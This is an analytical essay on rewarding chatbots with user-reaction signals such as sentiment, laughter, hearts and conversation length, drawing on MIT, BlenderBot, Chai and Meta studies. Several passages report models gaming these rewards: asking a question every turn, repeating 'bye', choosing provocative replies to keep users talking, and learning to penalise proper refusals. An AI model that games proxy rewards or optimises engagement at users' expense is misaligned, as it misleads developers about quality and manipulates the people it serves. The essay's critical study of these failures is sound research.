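Jhan, Liu and colleagues (2021) simulated the user in *CheerBots*. They trained a second chatbot on the speaker's side of EmpatheticDialogues, a set of about 25,000 conversations about emotional situations, and had it reply to the first chatbot. A researcher can read a simulated reply and judge whether it is plausible, which is hard to do with only a probability.

A classifier then assigns each message an emotion, and each emotion has a valence, a number for how pleasant it is. "Afraid" has a valence of −0.12 and "joyful" 0.85. The reward is the user's final valence minus the initial one:

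R = V(last message) − V(first message)

Taking a user from afraid to joyful therefore earns 0.97. Jhan and colleagues call this quantity "empathy valence", so in their system improving someone's mood counts as empathy by definition. In their opening example, a person has failed an exam, and they prefer the reply "Don't worry. You will pass next time" to "Again? You should have passed!", as almost anyone would. But the first reply makes a promise that the chatbot can't keep, and it ignores what failing meant to the person. A reply that asked about this might lower the user's valence.

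### A bereaved user and a flattered one

In one invented conversation, Ruth mentions in passing that she is tired and that it's the 14th. The chatbot remembers that this was her late husband's birthday and asks about him. She writes at length and feels understood, but is still sad when she leaves. In a second invented conversation, Tom shares a poem. The chatbot tells him it's the best it has ever read, and he jokes about winning a Nobel Prize. The numbers below are illustrative.

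| Signal | Ruth | Tom | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sentiment, from −1 to 1 | −0.6 | 0.6 | Tom |
| Most positive message after the most negative one | No (0) | Yes (1) | Tom |
| "Ha"s in genuine laughter | 0 | 4 | Tom |
| Words per message | 60 | 8 | Ruth |
| Turns | 12 | 7 | Ruth |
| Similarity of message and reply | 0.7 | 0.4 | Ruth |
| Question score per reply | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie |
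| Sentiment of last message minus first | −0.3 | 0.6 | Tom |

Tom's conversation scored higher on some signals and Ruth's on others, so the result depends on how a developer combines them. If she gives each signal's 2019 weight to the conversation that scored higher on it, Tom's gets a total of 0.437 and Ruth's gets 0.406. If the chatbot had asked Ruth slightly more questions, her conversation would have scored higher overall, by 0.563 to 0.437.

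Multiplying the weights by the raw numbers gives a different answer again. Words elicited would contribute 8.9 for Ruth and 1.2 for Tom, a gap large enough to outweigh everything else, so Ruth's conversation would score much higher. Under the 2020 weights, Tom's conversation scores higher, by 0.60 to 0.30, if his chatbot sounded more cheerful, if both similarity measures favour Ruth's, and if Ruth's chatbot repeated more words because it stayed on one subject.

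The chatbot understood Ruth and only praised Tom, but whether Ruth's conversation scores higher than Tom's depends on question marks and units of measurement. When her conversation does score higher, it is because she typed a lot.

### When the score misreads the message

Part of the problem is measurement error. Felbo and colleagues tested DeepMoji on messages that people had labelled, after retraining it for each test on labelled examples of the same kind. When the only options were positive and negative, it misclassified 12% of tweets and 7% of YouTube comments. On another set of tweets with a neutral option, it misclassified 42%, which still beat the previous best system. The neutral option matters because so much ordinary chat is neutral. Jaques and colleagues instead applied hand-picked weights to DeepMoji's emoji predictions, so their reward probably misclassified a larger share of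 messages than DeepMoji did in these tests.

Random errors would do limited damage. If a classifier reverses a positive or negative label with probability *e*, whatever the message, the average score is multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. At 12%, the difference between a good reply and a bad one shrinks to 76% of its true size, but the good reply still scores higher on average. Errors that depend on the kind of reply are worse, because they can make the bad reply score higher on average.

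Sarcasm produces such errors. "Oh great, thanks, very helpful" tends to follow a bad reply, and a classifier that labels it positive rewards the chatbot for that reply. On two sets of posts from debate forums, DeepMoji detected sarcasm with F1 scores of 0.69 and 0.75. F1 combines false alarms and misses, and a perfect score is 1.

Politeness causes a similar problem. In one conversation that Jaques and colleagues published, a malfunctioning chatbot wrote "you are so good for you... you are so good..." and the user answered "thanks, i appreciate that". The classifier may have correctly scored the reply as positive, but the reply doesn't show that the user was happy with the conversation.

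Very short messages give a classifier little information. "No" is a good sign after "Do you want to stop?" and a bad sign after "Did that help?", but DeepMoji processes only the message itself. Jaques and colleagues removed one-character messages, profanity and invalid inputs from their 2020 data, about 2% of the exchanges in total. Removing profanity made the chatbot less likely to learn to swear, but it probably also removed some of the clearest complaints.

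The scores also depend on the user's language and dialect. DeepMoji was trained only on English tweets, so it has little basis for scoring a message in Spanish, and it had fewer examples of dialects that are rare on Twitter. Jaques and colleagues collected their conversations from online workers in the United States, and they advise developers to gather a more representative set before releasing a product. Counting "ha" misses the Spanish "jaja". If the count includes "ha" inside longer words, it also counts ordinary English words as laughter, and "I hate that" scores as high as "haha". Ruth writes 60 words at a time about what her husband had and what he was like, and the words "had", "that" and "what" could trigger the laughter reward.

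DeepMoji is old, and a developer today could instead have a large language model rate the user's feelings from the whole conversation. The model should make fewer mistakes with sarcasm, short replies and languages other than English, but it would still give Ruth a low score because she is sad.

### When the user is sad and the chatbot did well

An empathetic reply may let someone express grief that she was holding back, much as the therapy client Mark moved into sadness once he felt understood. A reward based on her sentiment would then fall, even if the sentiment classifier were perfect.

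In another example from outside chatbots, Tammy Lenski's *Unburied empathy* describes a study of how doctors talk to families facing harrowing decisions. Her *How to be truly helpful when someone is upset* places the study in paediatric intensive care in 2018. The doctors often said something empathetic and then "buried" it by going straight to medical jargon, by adding "but" and a fact, or by letting a colleague interrupt with data. This either stalled the decision or stopped relatives from mourning aloud or asking for a moment to collect themselves. The families seemed less emotional, so a sentiment score might well have been higher when the empathy was buried. The researchers thought people may need to go through such emotions to decide rationally.

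A single score also can't represent mixed feelings. In three experiments on validation, the psychologists had 307 students recall things that had made them angry, and measured positive and negative emotion separately. Medical Xpress (2020) reported that people can feel sad and overwhelmed but also hopeful and curious in the same period. DeepMoji's 64 probabilities could capture some of this, but the weighted sum loses it. A message with half its probability on a crying face (−1) and half on a heart (+1) scores 0, the same as a neutral message about the bus timetable. The score may miss Ruth's gratitude for the same reason.

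Psychologists disagree, though, about whether comfort should leave people sad. An article in The Psychologist on how different cultures console the bereaved contrasts Sigmund Freud, who thought it necessary to explore negative emotions, with Aaron Beck, the founder of cognitive behavioural therapy, who focused on repairing mood. A developer who rewards a chatbot when users send cheerful messages is favouring Beck's approach, perhaps without realising it.

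Nils and Rimé tested a model that predicts an empathic listener will ease distress only temporarily, and that lasting recovery comes from a listener who helps the person see the event differently. If that's right, empathy might raise sentiment in the short run, but cheerful messages would be a poor guide to how the person does later.

Studies of grief suggest that the fit between an emotion and its context also matters. Diminich and Bonanno (2014) cite earlier research in which people whose emotional responses early in bereavement were insensitive to context grieved for longer. A sentiment score measures only how positive a message is, so it can't show whether the emotion fits its context.

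### Scoring the change

A plain sentiment reward gives a lower score to a chatbot that talks mostly to bereaved people than to one that talks mostly to lottery winners. Rewarding the change in sentiment removes much of that unfairness by subtracting each user's starting score, which makes conversations with different people easier to compare.

Training, however, compares different replies to the same person. Ruth's first message scores −0.2. If the chatbot asks about her husband, her next message scores −0.8. If it offers a quiz to take her mind off things, her next message scores 0.4, which is 1.2 higher. Scoring the change from one message to the next instead gives −0.8 − (−0.2) = −0.6 for the question and 0.4 − (−0.2) = 0.6 for the quiz. The difference is still 1.2, because the starting score is the same for both replies and cancels out. Scoring the change can make training less noisy,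 but it can't alter which reply scores higher.

Scoring over more turns can change which reply earns the higher reward. Jhan and colleagues also computed their reward over three turns. Adding up the changes from turn to turn gives the last valence minus the first, because everything in between cancels, so a temporary drop doesn't reduce the total. Suppose another user also starts at −0.2. A question that opens up the painful subject takes him to −0.8, then −0.3, then 0.3. A distraction takes him to 0.4, then −0.1, then −0.3. The distraction has the higher reward after one turn, but after three the question has earned 0.5 and the distraction −0.1.

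A reward that adds up the sentiment of every message, with later messages counting for less, would wrongly score the distraction above the question. With a discount of 0.5 per turn, the question gets −0.875 and the distraction 0.275. The MIT experiments discounted even more steeply, because the discount applied at every word the chatbot chose.

The sentiment transition used at MIT also allows for a temporary drop in sentiment, since it depends only on whether the high point came after the low point. But it can reward a chatbot for causing the low point. If a cheerful user would otherwise have grown slightly less cheerful, the chatbot could earn the reward by insulting him and then apologising. Subtracting the first message's sentiment score from the last's gives no bonus for this, because the first score is fixed before the chatbot says anything.

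Even that difference is negative for Ruth, whose last message scores −0.5, lower than her first. She may sleep better that night or ring her sister the next day, but neither would change the reward, which is fixed once she stops typing.

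## What happened when chatbots were trained on one signal at a time

In 2019 Jaques and colleagues trained eight chatbots that differed only in their rewards. Seven each learned from one signal in the MIT reward, such as the user's sentiment or the length of the conversation. The eighth learned from the upvotes and downvotes users had given individual replies. People then chatted with the bots and rated each one's empathy from 1 to 7. This is the most direct test of whether rewarding one of these signals makes people find a chatbot empathetic.

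### Learning from old conversations

The researchers had put more than 40 earlier chatbots online, some trained on film dialogue and some on Reddit, and had recorded 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a chatbot's response. The new chatbots learned only from these records, so the researchers could check what a chatbot had learned before any user talked to it. This also made the experiment practical, because researchers can score the same chats with as many different rewards as they like.

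The drawback of learning from fixed records is that the chatbot can't try anything out. These chatbots used Q-learning, in which the model estimates how much reward will follow each possible next word and learns to prefer the word with the highest estimate. Estimates for words that rarely appear at that point in the records are unreliable, and the highest of them is usually too high. Suppose 100 words would each really earn a reward of 5, and the estimates scatter around 5 with a standard deviation of 2. The highest estimate will be about 10. A chatbot in live conversation would use the overrated word, receive 5 and correct its estimate, but one that learns from fixed records can't. The error tends to grow with the number of words, and these chatbots had 20,000 to choose from.

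Jaques and colleagues took two precautions. They computed each estimate of future reward five times, with different random parts of the network switched off, and used the lowest. They also added a KL penalty, a cost for moving a model's output distribution away from that of a reference model. The reference model was the prior, meaning the chatbot as it was before reinforcement learning. Training then maximises

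L(q) = E[r(τ)]/c − KL(q ‖ p)

Here τ is a sequence of words that the chatbot might produce, q(τ) is its probability under the chatbot in training, and p(τ) is its probability under the prior. The first term is the average reward when the chatbot in training does the talking, divided by a constant c. The researchers set c to 2, and a larger c would make the reward count for less. The second term is

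KL(q ‖ p) = E[log q(τ) − log p(τ)]

This is 0 when the two models agree, and it grows as the trained chatbot favours sequences that the prior would rarely produce.

For a single word *a* in conversation *s*, the objective comes to

r(s, a)/c + log p(a | s) − log π(a | s)

The term log p(a | s) is a large negative number when the prior would hardly ever use the word a in context s, so it penalises unrealistic sentences. The term −log π(a | s) favours a policy that spreads its choices over many words, which discourages the chatbot from repeating a few stock phrases.

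Ignoring discounting, the best policy under this objective makes q(τ) proportional to p(τ) × e^(r(τ)/c). With c = 2, if two replies are equally likely under the prior and one has a reward 2 higher, the policy makes that reply about 2.7 times as likely as the other. A garbled reply that is a billion times less likely than another under the prior would need a reward about 41 higher to be equally likely under this policy.

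### Asking a question every turn

Jaques and colleagues also trained a chatbot on all seven signals without the penalty. It asked a question every turn, and every reply was the maximum length of 30 tokens (roughly, words). One of its questions was "where did you say to me?" The question signal depends only on the chatbot's own text, so it could get that part of the reward whatever the user said. The chatbot's language moved steadily further from the prior's during training.

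The chatbots with the penalty wrote recognisable English and became more polite and cheerful. One greeted a user with "i'm so happy that you're not alone". Cheerful phrases had presumably preceded happy messages in the old chats, so the chatbots could use them to earn the reward within the limits set by the penalty.

### The empathy ratings

Ninety online workers rated the bots on overall quality and empathy, among other things. They gave 718 sets of ratings, each after at least three turns with a bot. All eight bots in this table were trained with the KL penalty.

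| Signal rewarded | Empathy | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| User's sentiment | 3.23 ± 0.55 | 2.47 ± 0.32 |
| User's laughter | 3.20 ± 0.55 | 1.96 ± 0.38 |
| Sentiment transition | 2.84 ± 0.48 | 2.02 ± 0.31 |
| Questions | 2.60 ± 0.41 | 2.29 ± 0.37 |
| Words elicited | 2.55 ± 0.46 | 2.11 ± 0.32 |
| Similarity | 2.52 ± 0.48 | 1.93 ± 0.34 |
| Conversation length | 2.48 ± 0.45 | 2.20 ± 0.40 |
| Users' votes | 2.42 ± 0.46 | 2.14 ± 0.38 |

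The margins are 95% confidence intervals from 45 ratings per bot, according to the 2020 follow-up by Jaques and colleagues, which reprints the figures. Comparing two bots requires combining their margins. For sentiment and conversation length, the combined margin is √(0.55² + 0.45²) = 0.71, just below the 0.75 difference in empathy. The difference exceeds the combined margin in four of the 28 possible pairs. In these, the bots trained on sentiment and laughter each scored higher than the bots trained on conversation length and votes. With 28 comparisons, one or two would probably pass this test by chance even if all the bots were equally empathetic.

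Comparing groups of signals is safer than comparing individual ones. The 2019 paper classes sentiment and the sentiment transition as "sentiment-based" signals, and conversation length and words elicited as "engagement-based" ones. Chatbots trained on the sentiment-based signals scored an average of 0.52 higher on empathy, with a margin of error of 0.49. This is modest evidence that rewarding how users feel works better than rewarding how much they chat. The order within each pair could easily be due to chance.

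These calculations treat the ratings of different bots as independent. Each worker rated about eight bots, so comparing bots within each worker could be more precise, but that requires the individual ratings. The margins also cover only differences between raters. Each reward was used to train only one bot, and a second training run might have produced a better or worse one.

The test of conversation length may also have been unfair. Paid workers have reasons to stop chatting that have little to do with the chatbot, and on this site they could move on to the rating page after three turns. Chat length is probably weaker evidence about a chatbot when it comes from these workers than when it comes from people who started chatting because they wanted company.

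The laughter bot received almost the highest empathy score, even though its overall quality was among the worst and its replies had less to do with what the user had just said than those of any other bot in the table (1.93 out of 7). Jaques and colleagues counted stock phrases in each bot's replies and found that this one had become the most cheerful and supportive, using phrases like "it will get better". The raters seem to have counted this kindness as empathy, even though the bot showed little understanding.

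The babbling chatbot without the penalty scored 2.58 for empathy, slightly higher than the bots trained on conversation length, words elicited or similarity, but the differences are far too small to mean anything. The scale is a crude measure of empathy, because its scores don't separate those bots from one that talks nonsense.

### Better reactions, worse ratings

These results don't show that the rewards helped, because the bots could all have been worse than the chatbot they started from, called the prior. In a 2019 footnote, Jaques and colleagues reported that users reacted better to the trained models than to the prior but did not rate their quality higher. In the follow-up, the prior scored 3.45 for empathy and 3.11 for quality, higher on both measures than all eight single-signal bots.

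The difference in empathy between the prior and the sentiment bot is small enough to be chance. The conversation-length bot scored 0.97 lower than the prior, which is more than the combined margin of 0.65, so rewarding longer conversations seems to have made the chatbot less empathetic in this experiment. Even the sentiment bot had clearly lower quality than the prior.

Jaques and colleagues ran a new experiment in 2020, with a simpler starting model and about three times as many recorded exchanges. Eighty workers gave 600 sets of ratings, 40 for each bot, this time after chatting for at least six turns. The researchers left out conversation length, which had failed their check against users' votes. In the same check, upvoted replies had been more cheerful and less repetitive.

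| Signal rewarded | Empathy | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Less repetition by the chatbot | 3.65 ± 0.61 | 2.48 ± 0.45 |
| Users' votes | 3.30 ± 0.45 | 2.53 ± 0.51 |
| User's sentiment | 3.23 ± 0.55 | 2.60 ± 0.49 |
| Chatbot's own sentiment | 3.20 ± 0.41 | 1.90 ± 0.45 |
| User's laughter | 3.08 ± 0.48 | 2.53 ± 0.47 |
| Words shared with the user | 3.08 ± 0.46 | 2.58 ± 0.52 |
| Similarity in meaning | 2.75 ± 0.46 | 2.05 ± 0.41 |
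| Questions | 2.70 ± 0.48 | 2.43 ± 0.52 |
| None (the prior) | 3.08 ± 0.53 | 2.65 ± 0.46 |

Votes went from last place to second, a rise of 0.88, which exceeds the combined margin of 0.64. So the 2019 conclusion that users' sentiment is a much better reward than their votes did not hold up, at least for empathy. The larger set of chats may have contained enough votes to learn from, or the 2019 bot may have come from a bad training run. Bots trained on sentiment and laughter again scored higher than those trained on questions and similarity in meaning, but these differences are within the margins.

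The bot trained not to repeat itself got the highest empathy score, even though its reward did not measure the user's feelings. Its lead over the sentiment bot could be chance. Still, a chatbot from 2020 could plausibly seem more empathetic just by not repeating itself, since repetition is a fairly clear sign that nobody is listening. The bot trained to sound cheerful scored well on empathy but had the lowest quality score in the table, much like the laughter bot of 2019.

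The strongest evidence against using user reactions to measure empathy comes from two bots trained on all the 2020 signals together, with slightly different versions of Q-learning. Users sent these bots happier messages and more laughter than they sent the prior, so a developer who looked only at the messages would have concluded that training had made the chatbot more pleasant to talk to. But users rated the bots' empathy at 2.28 and 2.40, compared with 3.08 for the prior. The larger gap is outside the margins of error.

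Jaques and colleagues suspect that the bots narrowed their replies to a few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards in the records. The trained bots repeated themselves more than the prior did, and their ratings fell most on diversity.

### What keeps real users replying

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, compared similar signals using people who had chosen to chat. Their data was 3.1 million messages that the public sent to Meta's chatbot BlenderBot between August 2022 and January 2023, along with its replies. For each signal, they labelled a reply good or bad according to what the user did next, and trained a classifier to predict that label. They then had BlenderBot write 20 candidate replies and used the one the classifier scored highest. This is a milder form of optimisation than reinforcement learning,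 because BlenderBot itself didn't change.

Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with BlenderBot's usual ones. The instructions defined a good reply as sensible, engaging and friendly, and didn't mention empathy. The net win rate below is the percentage of comparisons that the chosen reply won minus the percentage it lost. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to classify whether replies were controversial or unfriendly, and its labels matched their judgements more than 90% of the time.

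| What the user's next message had to be | Net win rate | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Usual BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Any message at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| At least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| At least 5 words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| At least 5 words and not negative | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| At least 5 words and positive | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| At least 5 words and joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

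Choosing replies likely to get any answer produced the most controversial replies and didn't improve on the usual BlenderBot. Pang and colleagues suggest that these replies provoked people into responding once more. Choosing for joy halved the share of controversial replies. Out of 200 replies per signal, 49 were controversial when chosen to get any answer and 17 when chosen for joy, a gap far too large to be chance. The rise in unfriendly replies from 9% to 12.5% is a difference of only seven replies, which could be chance.

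The signal with the highest net win rate rewarded user messages of at least 20 words, so an engagement signal can pick better replies. But message length is a poor measure of kindness because, as Pang and colleagues point out, a long message might be a tirade against the chatbot.

Pang and colleagues also warn that avoiding controversy may prevent serious conversations about injustice or unhappy events in everyday life. A chatbot that picks the reply most likely to bring joy would be unlikely to ask Ruth about her husband.

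They also tried the number of further messages the user would send, which is the signal closest to XiaoIce's turn count. They gave up on it because their classifier could predict whether this number would pass a given threshold only 58.7% of the time at best, when guessing would be right 50% of the time. A single reply apparently contains little information about how long the rest of the conversation will be. If so, a reward based on the total number of turns is mostly noise as a measure of any one reply, and a developer needs an enormous number of conversations to learn from it.

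### Learning from reactions in 2025 and 2026

The chatbots in the MIT experiments had fewer than 100 million parameters, lost track of the topic after a few messages and scored around 3 out of 7 for empathy. Today's models don't have those problems, so the experiments' ranking of signals may no longer apply to them. The recent studies of learning from users' reactions haven't retested the ranking. They cover helpfulness, personalisation and engagement, and none compares users' empathy ratings for modern models that were each trained on a single signal.

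*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. About 82% contained no explicit feedback on the previous reply, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. Some of the negative messages complained about a reply that had correctly refused a dangerous request. A small number of these complaints can evidently teach a reward model to penalize proper refusals. When Peng and colleagues corrected the labels on 572 such cases in a set of about 186,000, their model's accuracy at preferring proper refusals rose from 28.5% to 90.4%.

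Praise has a similar problem. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, because users tended to thank the model for complying when it should have refused. A reward based on sentiment would count those thanks the same as any other praise.

Most satisfied users don't react, and those who do may not be typical. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats a reaction such as a like as depending on both whether the user preferred the reply and whether she bothered to respond. Suppose 80% of users like one kind of reply but only 1% of those press the heart button, while 60% like another kind and 5% of those press it. The first kind gets 0.8 hearts per 100 replies and the second gets 3, so a reward based on hearts favours the kind that fewer people liked.

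Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which replies from the Meta AI assistant would receive a heart from users. About 0.1% of replies did. They added the model's score to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, then ran an A/B test with at least a million user messages per version. A small weight on hearts raised their frequency by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large raised it by 28%. The biggest increases were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Scores from the helpfulness reward model fell by 4% with the smaller weight and 16% with the larger one.

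Users often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data, replies that contained "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The trained models therefore said "bye" more often. It appeared in 0.72% of the original model's replies and 2.8% of replies from the model with the larger weight, which sometimes repeated it turn after turn to a user who hadn't finished. Both trained models also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

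In one example from Han and colleagues, a user says their day is going badly. The ordinary reply ends by asking what is on the user's mind. The reply that the reward model scored higher leaves out that question, says that tough times are temporary and offers a list of resources. Neither this reward nor the one used to train the MIT chatbot without a penalty depended on whether the user wanted to be asked questions. The MIT chatbot learned to ask them endlessly, while this reward pushed a far more capable model towards not asking.

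Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because hearts predicted whether people would come back. Among new users, a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of replies with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This comparison ranks the signals by how well they predict engagement, so it can't show which of them tracks empathy.

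*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how another team at Meta built models for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's main reward came from paid annotators, who judged which of two replies was more engaging. The team also tried predicting five user reactions: continuing the chat within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. They kept only continuing and thumbs-up, which had performed most reliably, and used them to select training examples. They found users' reactions noisy even after extensive filtering, and describe how to use them well in reinforcement learning as an open question.

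Other researchers train on the content of the user's message instead of reducing it to a score. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, found that 26.5% of user messages in WildChat were second attempts at a request that included some feedback. They had a model rewrite its reply using that feedback, then trained it to prefer the rewrite. Ten people compared replies from the trained and original models, and preferred the trained model's replies 72.6% of the time. But the method needed a separate reward model to filter out bad rewrites. In an automated evaluation, the trained model gained 23.4 points with this filter and 2.5 without it.

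Most of these conversations were not about feelings. Among the WildChat users Jin and colleagues studied, 84.5% preferred a serious, formal and professional tone, and 4.9% preferred a casual, friendly and humorous one. Companion app users probably want something else, so the method's success here may not carry over to them.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without a reward model altogether. They show the model the user's next message and compute how likely it would have been to write each word of its earlier reply if it had known what was coming:

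A = log π(word | conversation, next message) − log π(word | conversation)

Training makes words with a positive A more likely and words with a negative A less likely. For example, a user might ask for a yes or no, get a whole sentence and complain. Given the complaint, the model assigns the extra words a lower probability, so A is negative for them. If the user's next message has nothing to do with the reply, A is close to zero and the model barely changes. After training on 14,000 WildChat conversations, an 8-billion-parameter model improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on a standard test of instruction-following and from 13.7% to 16.2% on a standard test of creative writing.

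This method has no term that penalizes a reply because the next message is sad, so it avoids the most obvious fault of a sentiment reward. No one has tested whether it would teach a chatbot to comfort Ruth. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that it can't distinguish a user with good intentions from one who is steering the model towards harmful behaviour. It also needs a next message to learn from, so a user who feels misunderstood and leaves without replying has no effect on the model.

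## Training live products on continued chatting

Developers can train a chatbot by treating a user's departure without a reply as a judgment of the chatbot's last message. Chai Research did this with an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) explains how the company turned ordinary use of the app into training labels without paying anyone to judge replies.

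### Blaming the last reply

Suppose a conversation has N turns. Chai's main label marks reply *i* as engaging (1) if the user sent at least K more messages after it, and as not engaging (0) otherwise:

yᵢ = 1 if i ≤ N − K, and yᵢ = 0 if i > N − K

In a ten-turn conversation with K = 2, the first eight replies get a 1 and the last two get a 0. Setting K to 2 produced longer conversations than setting it to 1, and larger values didn't lengthen them further.

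This label counts the chatbot's last reply in every conversation as a failure, even if the user left because their bus arrived or the reply was a well-timed "sleep well".

Chai also tried two labels that depend on the user's opinion of a reply. One is 0 if the user pressed the app's button for a different reply. The other uses star ratings, which the app requests for 5% of replies. These ratings contain little information, because 84% are the maximum of four stars.

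The company then trained a reward model, a small language model that takes the recent conversation and a reply and estimates the probability that the label is 1. The data set has 50 million examples, one for each reply by the chatbot. A conversation of 500 turns supplies 500 examples, 499 of them marked engaging when K = 1, while a conversation of five turns supplies five. Unless the developers correct for this, heavy users have far more influence than anyone else on which replies the reward model scores as engaging.

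Chai left the chatbot itself unchanged. Like the BlenderBot researchers, it used the reward model to pick the best of several candidate replies, with four candidates at each turn. Choosing from 16 candidates made conversations about 14% longer than choosing from four but took four times as much computation.

More computation can also mean a longer wait, so Irvine and colleagues tested delay by itself. Adding one second shortened conversations by 3%, and adding two seconds shortened them by 6%. A measure of empathy should stay the same when only something else changes, but conversation length fell even though the delay didn't change how well the chatbot understood anyone.

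### Longer conversations and returning users

Chai tested its reward models in A/B tests on the live app. A model trained on 12 million examples of the continuation label increased mean conversation length by 51%, and the largest increase the company reports is 70%.

A few conversations are long enough to distort the average length. On one day in October 2022, half of the app's 531,044 conversations had ten messages or fewer, counting both sides, while 0.1% had more than 5,000. If the tail of this distribution continued indefinitely along the curve that Irvine and colleagues drew for it, the average would be infinite. They therefore averaged only conversations of up to 100 messages. This keeps very long conversations from dominating the average, but a conversation that grows past the limit is no longer counted. For example, conversations of 10, 20 and 90 messages average 40, but if the longest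 grows to 110, the average falls to 15.

The most informative experiment compared three reward models over thirty days, each on a separate group of new users, and measured changes relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Replies users asked to replace | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% ± 4.4 |
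| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% ± 4.5 |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% ± 4.5 |

Rewarding continuation lengthened conversations more than six times as much as avoiding replacement requests did, but it improved retention only half as much. The 12.6-point difference in retention is twice the combined margin of 6.3. Combining the two labels gave the best retention, but the 5.6-point lead over the replacement label alone is within the margins. It is therefore unclear whether predicting continuation helps retention once the label includes users' dissatisfaction.

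XiaoIce's designers defended turn counts by appealing to long-term engagement, but the two diverged here. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports a similar pattern for Zo, an earlier Microsoft chatbot, where the users with the longest sessions had fewer of them and the most frequent users had shorter ones. This is only a correlation, and some of it may reflect limited free time, since a person with one spare hour a week can have one long chat or several short ones.

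Chai's results don't show what the chosen replies were like. Pang and colleagues found that picking BlenderBot replies likely to get an answer raised the share that asked for information from 32.5% to 47.5%. Asking a question is an easy way to get another message, even if the user didn't want to be asked.

### How Meta trains its characters

Meta began using a more elaborate system in July 2024, when it launched AI characters that users can create and share on its social apps. Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions of the model behind these characters, V1 to V15, built on Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They say they aim to improve engagement. They call their process CharacterFlywheel because conversations with each version supply training data for the next.

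The team first samples recent conversations. At least 10% of the sample comes from the first turn of a chat, because first impressions matter, and no character can supply more than 3%. Annotators read a character's description, the conversation so far and two possible replies, and choose the more engaging reply. Some work from recorded conversations, while others chat with the character and choose a reply at every turn. They also flag unnecessary refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite bad replies. The team filters out pairs that differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model doesn't learn to prefer replies just because they are longer or use more emojis.

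The reward model gives each reply a score *r*, and the difference between two scores determines how likely an annotator is to prefer the first:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A scores one point higher, and 88% when A scores two points higher. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

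The final reward model that Nie and colleagues evaluated agreed with annotators on 75% of the pairs from recorded conversations and 65% of those from live ones, where guessing would get 50%. Earlier reward models, tested on pairs from after their training data ended, agreed on 56% to 62% for recorded conversations and 50% to 55% for live ones. The task is difficult partly because people disagree about what is engaging. When three annotators judged each pair, a trained reward model was about 71% accurate on the pairs where all three agreed, but only about 60% accurate at matching one annotator picked at random.

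A separate classifier predicts whether the user will continue the conversation within ten minutes. It is trained on what real users did, so it needs no annotators. In the training data, a user who reads a kind reply, puts down her phone and calls her sister gets the same label as one who closes the app in disgust.

Meta uses these scores in rejection sampling. For each sampled conversation, a model writes several replies. The reward model scores them, and the classifiers for continuing and for thumbs-up supply additional scores for ranking them. The best reply becomes a training example if its score is above a threshold. Chai's method only selects a reply, but Meta also trains the next version of its model to imitate the selected replies, which makes it more likely to write such replies at the first attempt.

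After a short round of training to correct urgent problems with safety and style, the team uses reinforcement learning. The model generates a group of replies to the same conversation, and the algorithm compares each reply's score with the group's average. A KL penalty limits how far the model drifts. Training on conversations with the latest version of the model instead of earlier versions increased one of Meta's measures of engagement by 10.6%.

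During reinforcement learning, Meta optimises one reply at a time, and no real or simulated user answers it. The reward is therefore a prediction of what annotators find engaging, and does not directly depend on conversation length. Continued chatting affects the model through the ranking of training examples and through Meta's tests of the new version on users at the end of each cycle.

### Engagement breadth and depth

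Each test runs for seven days and usually gives the new version to 10% of traffic and the current one to another 10%. Meta calculates two measures for each group. Breadth is the average share of days on which a user engages:

breadth = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/|D|) Σ_d Yᵢ,d

Here n is the number of users in the group, |D| is the number of days, and Yᵢ,d is 1 if user *i* engaged on day *d* and 0 otherwise. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all:

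depth = Σᵢ Sᵢ / Σᵢ Aᵢ

Sᵢ is the user's total engagement over the test, and Aᵢ is 1 if that total is above zero and 0 otherwise. The formulas would work for many kinds of behaviour. In an appendix, Nie and colleagues give the number of messages sent as an example of S.

Suppose one user sends 60 messages over six days, another sends three messages on one day, and a third sends none. Breadth is (6/7 + 1/7 + 0)/3 = 0.33, and depth is 63/2 = 31.5. If the second user also sends none, breadth falls to 0.29 but depth rises to 60. Depth, like XiaoIce's turn count, can therefore rise when casual users leave, so it helps that Meta reports both measures.

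The table shows results for the versions after the public launch. The win rate is how often a reward model scored the new version's reply above the previous version's in the same conversation. "User traffic" means conversations with the public, and "internal traffic" means conversations with Meta's testers and contractors.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
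|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.38% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | +1.73% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | +2.09% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
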